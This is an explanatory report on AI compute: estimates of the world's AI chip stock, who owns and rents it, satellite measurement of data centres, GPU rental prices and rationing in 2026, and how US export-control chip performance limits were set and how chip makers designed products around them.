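By the end of 2025, companies had sold or delivered AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total excludes chips from several smaller designers and chips Nvidia still held, when its inventory of all kinds was worth $21 billion. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though retirements probably matter little so far because most of the chips are new.

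Some delivered chips aren't running yet. Nvidia books a sale when it hands the hardware to its immediate customer, which is often a server maker rather than a cloud company. Someone then has to build the server, ship it and install it. If that takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes six months, about 12 million H100e were running.

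A three-month delay makes such a difference because the stock roughly tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of those 20 million H100e were less than a year old.

There is little direct evidence of how long the delay is. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. But overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months in early 2025, after customers had received them. The range of 12 to 16 million therefore reflects two scenarios rather than a measured interval.

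*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimated in January that the total stock of AI computing power had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The two figures are compatible because the second covers only new sales. But if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate.

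AI compute is still growing extremely fast. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of what all chip designers combined had sold by the end of 2025. It shipped 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled because Google was moving to more powerful chips.

### Who owns the chips

Sales are easy to divide among owners when a company designs the chips for itself. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. This will get harder for TPUs, because Broadcom planned to start selling them directly to other companies, such as Anthropic, in 2026.

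Nvidia doesn't publish revenue shares for named customers. It says on investor calls that its biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it hasn't always counted the same group. For most of 2025 it gave the share of "large cloud service providers", which apparently excluded Meta because Meta had no cloud business. For the quarter to January 2026 it gave the share of its top five customers, which included Meta.

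The researchers split the total among companies by starting from analysts' estimates, which they compare with each company's capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta bought 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment. That seemed wrong for a company spending heavily on AI, so the researchers raised their estimate of its share to about 13%.

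The estimates also correct for discounts. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less than other customers, so their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue. If they are half the market and pay 10% less, the correction is (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 1.06. This 6% adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

Epoch AI currently estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An earlier Epoch AI post put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both figures are higher in the newer version, so part of the difference between the versions may come from revised data or rounding rather than new purchases. Epoch AI gives no uncertainty interval for either version.

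Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, three-quarters of it in TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, not counting the small number of chips it made itself. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, had around 850,000, including chips it had bought but not yet installed. CoreWeave's total is better supported than most because the company has published its power capacity and, up to 2024, its number of GPUs.

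About a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips belongs to owners the dataset doesn't list separately, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects and firms like Tesla. Chips smuggled into China probably passed through this group. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled total ranges from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

Ownership also doesn't show where a chip is. A chip owned by Microsoft may be in Virginia or Malaysia. In October 2026 Epoch AI added a separate dataset that estimates each country's share from customs records.

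### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures, since they rent nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates what each of five American developers had available at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
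| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about two large sites |

SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, is the AI lab that SpaceX bought. The documentation gives a slightly higher figure for it, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, but it ranks last with either figure.

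The OpenAI estimate is the strongest. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and the researchers converted this into a chip count by assuming that its mix of chips resembled Nvidia's sales. They also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

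Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute in several uncertain steps. It starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves about 3.4 million. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or about 1.6 million H100e. In its documentation, Epoch AI calls the similar figure for Meta "vibe-sy" and acknowledges that the 57% is mostly a guess.

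Anthropic's power figure of 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's total, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI may have wanted to show them that a competitor was behind. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. It may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and its Trainium and TPU chips are probably cheaper to rent. The amount of Trainium capacity at the Indiana and Mississippi campuses also supports a total of around a million or more, but that evidence depends partly on satellite pictures of Amazon buildings, and the chip counts were least accurate for Amazon.

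The five best-equipped developers together had about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running compute if 16 million H100e were running. If a longer installation delay meant that only 12 million were, DeepMind and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, and the five's share would be roughly 47%. So they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to other work, such as choosing what to show people on Instagram, running smaller companies' models, generating video and doing biology research.

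"Use" here means that a developer had the chips available. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how busy the chips were, and it can't tell from a chip count how much of the compute went to training. It says OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, based on reports about the company's spending.

### Measuring data centres from the outside

Another way to count chips is to look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and databases, then buys satellite pictures of them. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has rows of cooling units with fans outside or on the roof, lines of backup generators, and an electrical substation close by.

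The cooling equipment gives the best measure of size, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the power that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling. The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power needed for one chip and its share of the server gives a chip count.

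One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit listed the water flow through the towers, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Other checks were less exact. The model's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the values drawn from other evidence on a site's power. However, the researchers adjusted the model using some of that evidence, so it may do worse on new sites. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building that size.

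Permits help to catch such mistakes. Backup generators burn diesel, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit that lists the generators' number and size. For the site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI runs much of its work, the researchers had six sources on power, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. They settled on 147. Permits also cover planned buildings, though plans change. Many local governments outside the United States put nothing online.

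Estimating chips from power is less reliable because the researchers can't see the chips. Unless the company has said which chips it installed, they assume it used whatever it was buying three months earlier. Some standard Amazon buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, don't even have visible cooling fans.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dataset covered an estimated 44% of the world's working AI compute in September, across 86 sites, and about 46% by 3 December 2026. The 90% interval for the December figure is wide, from 30% to 79%, because the world total is uncertain. Most of the sites are in the United States, and many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing.

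That last gap matters for training rules. The cluster of about 32,000 H100s that could do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days draws about 41 megawatts before cooling, less than half the size at which coverage becomes patchy. A project of that size could be missing from every public dataset even if nobody tried to hide it. A large site in Epoch AI's data also isn't necessarily one large cluster, because Epoch treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

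### Why a limit in megawatts loosens

Electricity is attractive as a basis for rules, since a utility can meter it without knowing anything about chips. But the computing power that a megawatt supports keeps rising. Dividing OpenAI's disclosed power by Epoch AI's estimates of its compute gives:

| End of year | Power | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 1,940 |
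| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 1,550 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 1,090 |

OpenAI's electrical power grew by a factor of 9.5 in two years, and its computing power by a factor of 17. A limit of 100 megawatts would have allowed about 51,000 H100e at the 2023 ratio of computing power to electrical power, and 92,000 at the 2025 ratio. To keep the allowed computing power constant, a regulator would have had to lower the limit by about a quarter each year.

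The researchers calculated the H100e from the gigawatts, so these numbers aren't an independent measurement. The fall in watts per H100e reflects the chips they assume OpenAI was renting. The assumption is reasonable. CoreWeave's published figures for 2024, when nearly all its chips were Hoppers, work out at 1,440 watts per GPU, close to the 1,453 watts that the Epoch AI model uses for an H100. For Nvidia's later GB200, the model uses 2,090 watts per GPU, but each GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, so one H100e needs only about 830 watts. A new 100-megawatt site filled with GB200s could hold 121,000 H100e.

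Epoch AI estimates that since 2024 the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

The type of chip matters as well as its age. The same 100 megawatts would power only about 75,000 H100e of Trainium2s, so a power limit would constrain a company that depends on them much more than one that buys the newest Nvidia chips.

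A rule based on megawatts would also have to define which power it counts. A limit of 100 megawatts would allow about 143,000 H100s if it counts only the chips' rated power of 700 watts each, 69,000 if it counts IT power, and 49,000 if it also counts cooling and other losses, which add 40%. OpenAI's disclosure is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers think it refers to IT power, but they allow a 10% chance that it describes whole facilities.

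A limit set in H100e would avoid most of these difficulties, but enforcing it requires knowing which chips are in the building, and the meter at the substation measures only electricity.

### What a regulator could do with the counts

The finding that a few companies own most AI compute is unlikely to be overturned by errors in the estimates. If everyone outside the five hyperscalers owned 50% more than estimated, the five would still own 62%. A government that wanted records on most of the world's AI compute could get them from five American companies.

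Growth rates are fairly reliable too. If the estimates are always 20% too high, the error cancels out when one year's estimate is divided by another's. A bias that changes over time would distort the growth rate, as might happen when Google's chips start going to other owners.

Chip counts are much less useful for finding a particular cluster. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100e, enough for six of the 32,000-chip clusters described above. The uncertainty in the total is many times larger than that, so nobody could detect a missing cluster by subtracting known chips from estimated sales. The 29% of compute outside the five hyperscalers could supply about 180 such clusters. Most of that compute surely belongs to ordinary businesses, but finding the exceptions would require records of individual chips, which only the manufacturers and their customers have.

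Like a satellite picture, a count also can't show what the chips are calculating.

### Owner, operator and user

At Abilene, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 510,000 H100e by March 2026. If a reporting rule asked all three companies how much AI compute they "have", it could easily count those chips three times.

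If a regulator asked only owners to report their chips, it would avoid double counting, but OpenAI would report almost nothing. The 1.74 million H100e it uses would be split across reports from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, none of which knows the total. Asking only users would miss idle chips and would depend on developers to report honestly about machines in other companies' data centers. A regulator also needs to know who operates the machines, because the operator can disconnect them in an emergency. But the operator may know little about the work its customer is doing.

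Who uses the chips can also change much faster than the chips can be moved. SpaceX's own lab used the company's Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis until May 2026. SpaceX then agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. This shifted about 280,000 H100e from one frontier developer to another, equal to almost a quarter of what Anthropic had used at the end of 2025, without any chips having to move. Because SpaceX still owned the site, an annual register of owners would not have shown the change.

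Some companies both rent out compute and rent it from others. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else and rents some of it to Anthropic, but it has signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes some of it on to its own customers, which puts another company between the owner and the user.

A reporting rule could require one record for each group of chips, with separate entries for the owner, the operator and the current user. The owner and operator entries would need updating when somebody sells or moves the hardware, and the user entry whenever a large rental starts or ends.

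A count of AI compute by user has to define "user". When a business sends questions to Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon runs the chips, Anthropic made the model and the business decides what to ask. Epoch AI counts that capacity as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it, but doesn't count the capacity Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models as OpenAI's, because OpenAI doesn't pay for it. Including or excluding such capacity can change a developer's total by 10% to 25%, enough to move it across a reporting threshold even if no chips are added.

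## Cloud markets: how scarcity shows in prices, contracts and rationing

The prices buyers pay, the commitments they make in contracts, and the customers providers turn away are better evidence of how hard chips are to get than chip counts are.

### GPU-hour prices

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour (one GPU rented for an hour) had risen about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of a common product, an H100 on a one-year contract, rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers a month. It also arranges some deals, which gives it an interest in a busy market, but its survey recorded the long fall in prices before this rise.

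Renting an H100 should get cheaper as the chip ages, because newer chips do more work for the money. In early 2023, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In April 2026 it cost $2.10 to $2.70. The shortage had reversed the usual decline by then, but prices were still lower than in early 2023.

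Posted prices may not reflect a shortage at all. Providers rarely change on-demand prices, so when demand jumps, chips sell out before prices rise. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, yet SemiAnalysis' broader index, which averages prices across many clouds, stayed near $2.80 from October to March.

Prices kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that on 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100, and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the much newer B300. The B300 price in an index from the start-up Liquid Compute rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in the year to the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. By late November the index price had fallen 7%, to $7.19. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested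 by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply around the same time.

The indexes agree much more on the direction of rents than on the size of the change. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from Ornn Data, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which H100 rents rose 35% and H200 rents rose 160% between January and late October. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Renters may have paid a large premium for the memory, but Nebius raised its H200 price by only 20%, so the 160% rise may partly reflect a thin market.

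These differences matter for what a training run costs. The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier needs about 70 million H100-hours:

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | about $120 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | about $165 million |
| $4.50 (Nebius on demand, October 2026) | about $315 million |
| $5.60 (Sastry and colleagues' assumption) | about $390 million |

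An extra $45 million won't stop a leading developer. Finding 32,000 free chips might, since half the providers SemiAnalysis asked couldn't supply even 64.

### Who gets served first

Most AI compute is rented through private contracts, and the largest run for four or five years. AI developers dominate these large contracts, often renting 50 megawatts or more at a time, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. A long contract helps a cloud company pay for the hardware, because the company can borrow against the promised income. Lenders want a customer who will still be paying in five years, so cloud companies build clusters for rich developers, and start-ups compete for the remaining capacity.

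By spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had booked all the cloud capacity due to come online before August or September. Providers could demand longer contracts and prepayments above 20%. Developers were also renewing the contracts on their old H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

A signed contract doesn't always fix the price. Tom's Hardware's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* cites a Financial Times report that server makers raised prices for trading and finance firms after contracts were signed, mostly because of memory costs. One buyer said his firm had never refused an increase. Another buyer, XTX, went to court after Dell asked for at least $62 million on top of the agreed $549 million, although XTX had reportedly paid $5 million for a clause against such increases.

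The largest buyers pay most for chips that are already running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to both Bloomberg and the SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026). The firm commitment at any time is therefore closer to three months' payments, or $3.75 billion, than to $45 billion.

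Google's deal with SpaceX for 110,000 GPUs and related resources costs $920 million a month until June 2029, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), which cites Reuters and the filing. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour (at 730 hours a month), more than Nebius charges for a B300 on demand. The comparison is rough because the fee also covers other equipment, but Google doesn't seem to have got a bulk discount.

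SpaceX had spare chips during a shortage because it had trouble using them. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of mismatched chips and delays on the links between Colossus 1 and SpaceX's other data centres. Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers. It doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped cutting them at peak times, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

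### Who goes without

In the clearest reported case of a provider turning business away, Google told Meta around March 2026 that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*. Meta asked its staff to use the model more sparingly. The News International's *Google Gemini AI capacity shortage delays Meta's AI projects* adds that the shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal projects and that other customers had milder shortages.

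Gândul's *FT*, a Romanian article, notes that the report rests on unnamed sources and that Reuters couldn't verify it. But the report is consistent with Google's public statements. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a lack of compute had held back cloud revenue and helped to almost double the backlog of signed but undelivered contracts in one quarter.

Ordinary users experience the shortage as usage caps. Google used to limit Gemini subscribers by the number of prompts. In 2026, according to AI Central's *Sold Out*, it switched to limits based on the complexity of requests and the length of the conversation. The new limits track compute use much more closely, since a long reasoning task can use far more compute than a short question.

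Suppliers can also ration by nationality. Nvidia told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to another Financial Times report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction verbally and hasn't confirmed it. If the report is right, Nvidia is already setting conditions on who may rent its chips, without any regulator inspecting a data centre.

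Smaller organisations report a wider mix of constraints. In a survey by the Futurum Group, which sells research on the chip industry, 26% of decision-makers named accelerator supply as their biggest constraint and 23% named power and cooling. Futurum's *Chip Supply Is the Greatest Barrier to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) adds these together to get "nearly half", but slightly more than half named something else, such as budgets (15%) or a shortage of skilled staff (11%). The survey covers the second half of 2025, so most answers probably came before the worst of the shortage.

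### How long can the biggest developers outgrow the rest?

Epoch AI estimated in May that AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. The leading developers have been growing even faster than the industry, which they can do only while others have compute they can take over.

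Epoch AI illustrates this headroom with two developers, in effect OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's stock triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

**share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t**

It reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. The same growth rates also determine how much of each year's new supply the pair would need, if no chips retire:

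| Year | Share of world stock at year's end | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year, they would need more chips than the industry makes. Long before that, Google, Meta and everyone else would have to accept almost no new hardware, which is hard to believe of companies with their own AI labs.

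Epoch AI calls the calculation naïve, and it is best read as showing that the present growth rates can't both last. It assumes that they stay constant and that the two developers can buy whatever they need, although long contracts tie up much of the existing stock. The result depends much more on the growth rates than on the starting share. Epoch AI's estimate of that share for the end of 2025 was 15% to 20%, and starting from 15% delays each later date by exactly one year. If the developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take four and a half years to reach 40%.

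Once the developers can no longer take a larger share of total supply, their compute can grow only as fast as that supply does. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even after chips improve. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

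### Is scarcity a brake on AI?

Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, wrote in February that compute would be the "rate limit" on AI's effect on the economy and society. PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* quotes him and presents the idea of a built-in limit as somewhat cheering.

This is partly true. Meta's projects do seem to have been late, and Google would have sold more AI services if it had had enough chips. But the shortage constrained the developers with the most capable models least. Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly spending on compute, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, between the first and second quarters of 2026, while smaller buyers were struggling to find 64 GPUs.

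Scarcity also doesn't ration chips according to risk. A provider short of chips has a commercial reason to ask how much a customer will pay and for how long, but not whether a model has passed a safety test. A shortage can hold back protective uses of AI as easily as dangerous ones; Meta, for example, was using Gemini partly to detect scams and remove harmful content. Shortages also reward developers for getting more out of each chip, and they keep those improvements when chips become plentiful again.

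Nor does anyone control when this constraint loosens. B300 prices fell in November after new US curbs on Chinese access to advanced chips. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres which had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell the capacity to American ones. He is building an exchange for compute and has an interest in such trades, but his explanation makes sense. The curbs were meant to restrain AI in China, and they also made compute a little cheaper in the United States.

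A shortage can still give governments time to write rules and set up registers of chips. But they can't rely on it lasting, because a new factory or a fall in demand could end it before they are ready.

### Does governing through big providers entrench them?

Relying on a few large providers makes oversight easier, but it could also protect them from competition. If checking customers and reporting large jobs cost every provider $5 million a year, that would be 0.03% of the $15 billion a year SpaceX charges Anthropic, but 5% of a small provider's $100 million annual revenue. The small provider might leave the market or sell its capacity through a hyperscaler, as some specialist clouds already do to get cheaper loans.

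Many providers also compete with their customers. Google and SpaceX, for example, both rent chips to Anthropic and build rival models. If such a provider had to monitor its customers, it could learn what its rivals are building. If it also had to cut off rule-breakers, it could use that duty as an excuse to refuse rivals service. SpaceX can already end Anthropic's contract on 90 days' notice, and Elon Musk has said the company may take the capacity back, according to Huxiu.

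Defenders of compute governance can reply that the market became this concentrated without such rules. Chip shortages, five-year contracts and cheap credit already favour the largest firms, and a reporting duty adds little to their advantage. The rules can also limit the damage by sending reports to a regulator, keeping them from the provider's own AI lab, and requiring an official order before a provider cuts anyone off for safety reasons. The subsidies that Sastry and colleagues propose for university researchers could extend to small companies.

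That answers the worry about rivals better than the worry about costs. Exempting small jobs would spare small providers better than exempting the providers themselves, because a developer who wants to avoid oversight could use an exempt provider. If small jobs were exempt, a company renting 64 GPUs would have nothing to report, whichever cloud it used, while one renting 30,000 would have to report even at an obscure provider. Someone would still have to notice when a customer splits a large job among several clouds.

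## Chip performance limits in export law: how they are set and how products adapt

US export law is the longest-running attempt to control AI through hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022 and has revised the limits several times since. Nvidia usually responded with a new chip just within the limits. The rules therefore amount to a series of trials in which BIS chooses what to measure and chip designers find out how much they can still sell under that measure.

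### How the law scores a chip

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = peak speed (trillion operations/s) × bit length of each operation**

The law counts speed without sparsity. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989.5 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The H100 has the same processor and TPP as the H200, so for most chips, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives roughly their H100e.

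Under the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters can score a chip without running it, using the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. But the score, like an H100e count, doesn't account for memory or connections to other chips.

### October 2022: speed and links together

The 2022 rule already multiplied speed by bit length, though it didn't call the result TPP. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. BIS would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, scored 4,992 and had a 600 GB/s link, so it only just met both thresholds.

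Restricting links made sense for a rule aimed at large clusters. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the link limit and the processing speed limit, so designers could avoid the requirement by staying under either one. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its link cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100 with its link cut in the same way. Its processing speed was more than three times the limit, yet Nvidia could legally sell it to China without a licence.

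The rule counted any link speed that a chip could be programmed to reach, so a software limit that the buyer could undo wouldn't have been enough to comply.

### October 2023: processing power and density

A year later BIS dropped the link limit and restricted chips that exceeded either of two measures, as the National Law Review (2023) explained. One was TPP. The other was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A chip fell into the most restricted group if it had:

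- a TPP of at least 4,800
- or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

The density test addresses a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as using many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. If Nvidia cut the H100's 814-square-millimetre design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the limit. Ten equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside both tests, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

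The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800. It also created a lower band of restricted chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, this band covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the lower band's first limit. Because its TPP was above 1,600, its density had to stay under 3.2, so the processor had to be larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the full H100 design with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled, giving a density of 2.9. The density rule made the H20 an inefficient use of silicon, since each chip used as much as an H100 for 15% of the TPP.

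### What one score misses

The 2023 rule removed the limit on link speed, and the export rules had never limited memory. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 the same link speed as the H100 and faster memory. The figures below come from company specifications and, for the H20, press reports.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
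| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 896 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The difference matters most for inference. To write a token for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H100 can do this at most 48 times a second, an H20 57 times and an H200 69 times. By this measure the H20 is faster than the H100, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads memory 43% faster and has 141 gigabytes of it instead of 80.

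The H20 loses its lead when a provider serves many users in one batch. It can do about 37 operations at 16-bit precision for each byte it reads, against 295 for the H100, so it reaches its arithmetic limit with a batch of roughly 37 users. Training also needs far more arithmetic per byte, so the H20 is much weaker there. A TPP limit therefore restrains training and large-scale serving more than answering a few users quickly.

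By then, BIS had begun to control memory, but only memory sold separately. A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory to the list of restricted goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators. BIS still judged an H20 with its memory already attached mainly by its processor.

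In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. BIS was therefore restricting link speed again, and now memory bandwidth as well. A few months later the administration changed course again and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

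### Writing rules that last

Nvidia's first chips designed to comply with the limits, the A800 and H800, lasted about a year before new restrictions, and the next, the H20, lasted about a year and a half. Durable limits are hard to set partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to choose between acting quickly and seeking public comment on a draft first. When companies asked for more notice, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. BIS had consulted its technical advisers but published the 2022 rule without a public draft. It then received 43 sets of comments and used them to write the next version.

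BIS also asked for ideas that would limit clusters more directly. In its example, up to 256 accelerators inside one product could communicate with each other at full speed, but their communication with anything outside would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Chips with this cap could be exempt from the usual limits because they would be nearly useless for a very large training run. But a group of 256 H100s restricted this way could still serve many users, so the idea would do little to control inference.

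Chip factories also need tests for identifying restricted chips, because a Chinese company can design its own chip and have it made abroad. A factory may not know a design's TPP before making it, so the 2023 rule directed factories to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign if a restricted company ordered it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added more checks for factories and packaging firms.

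### Limiting quantity: the AI Diffusion Rule

Limiting the performance of each chip doesn't stop a country from buying more chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much computing capacity most countries could import. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the worry was Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and that Malaysia alone had been adding around three gigawatts of data centres, much of it for those companies.

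The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could trade chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could get none. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls the rest the "middle tier", which included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Each of those countries had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027:

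**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s**

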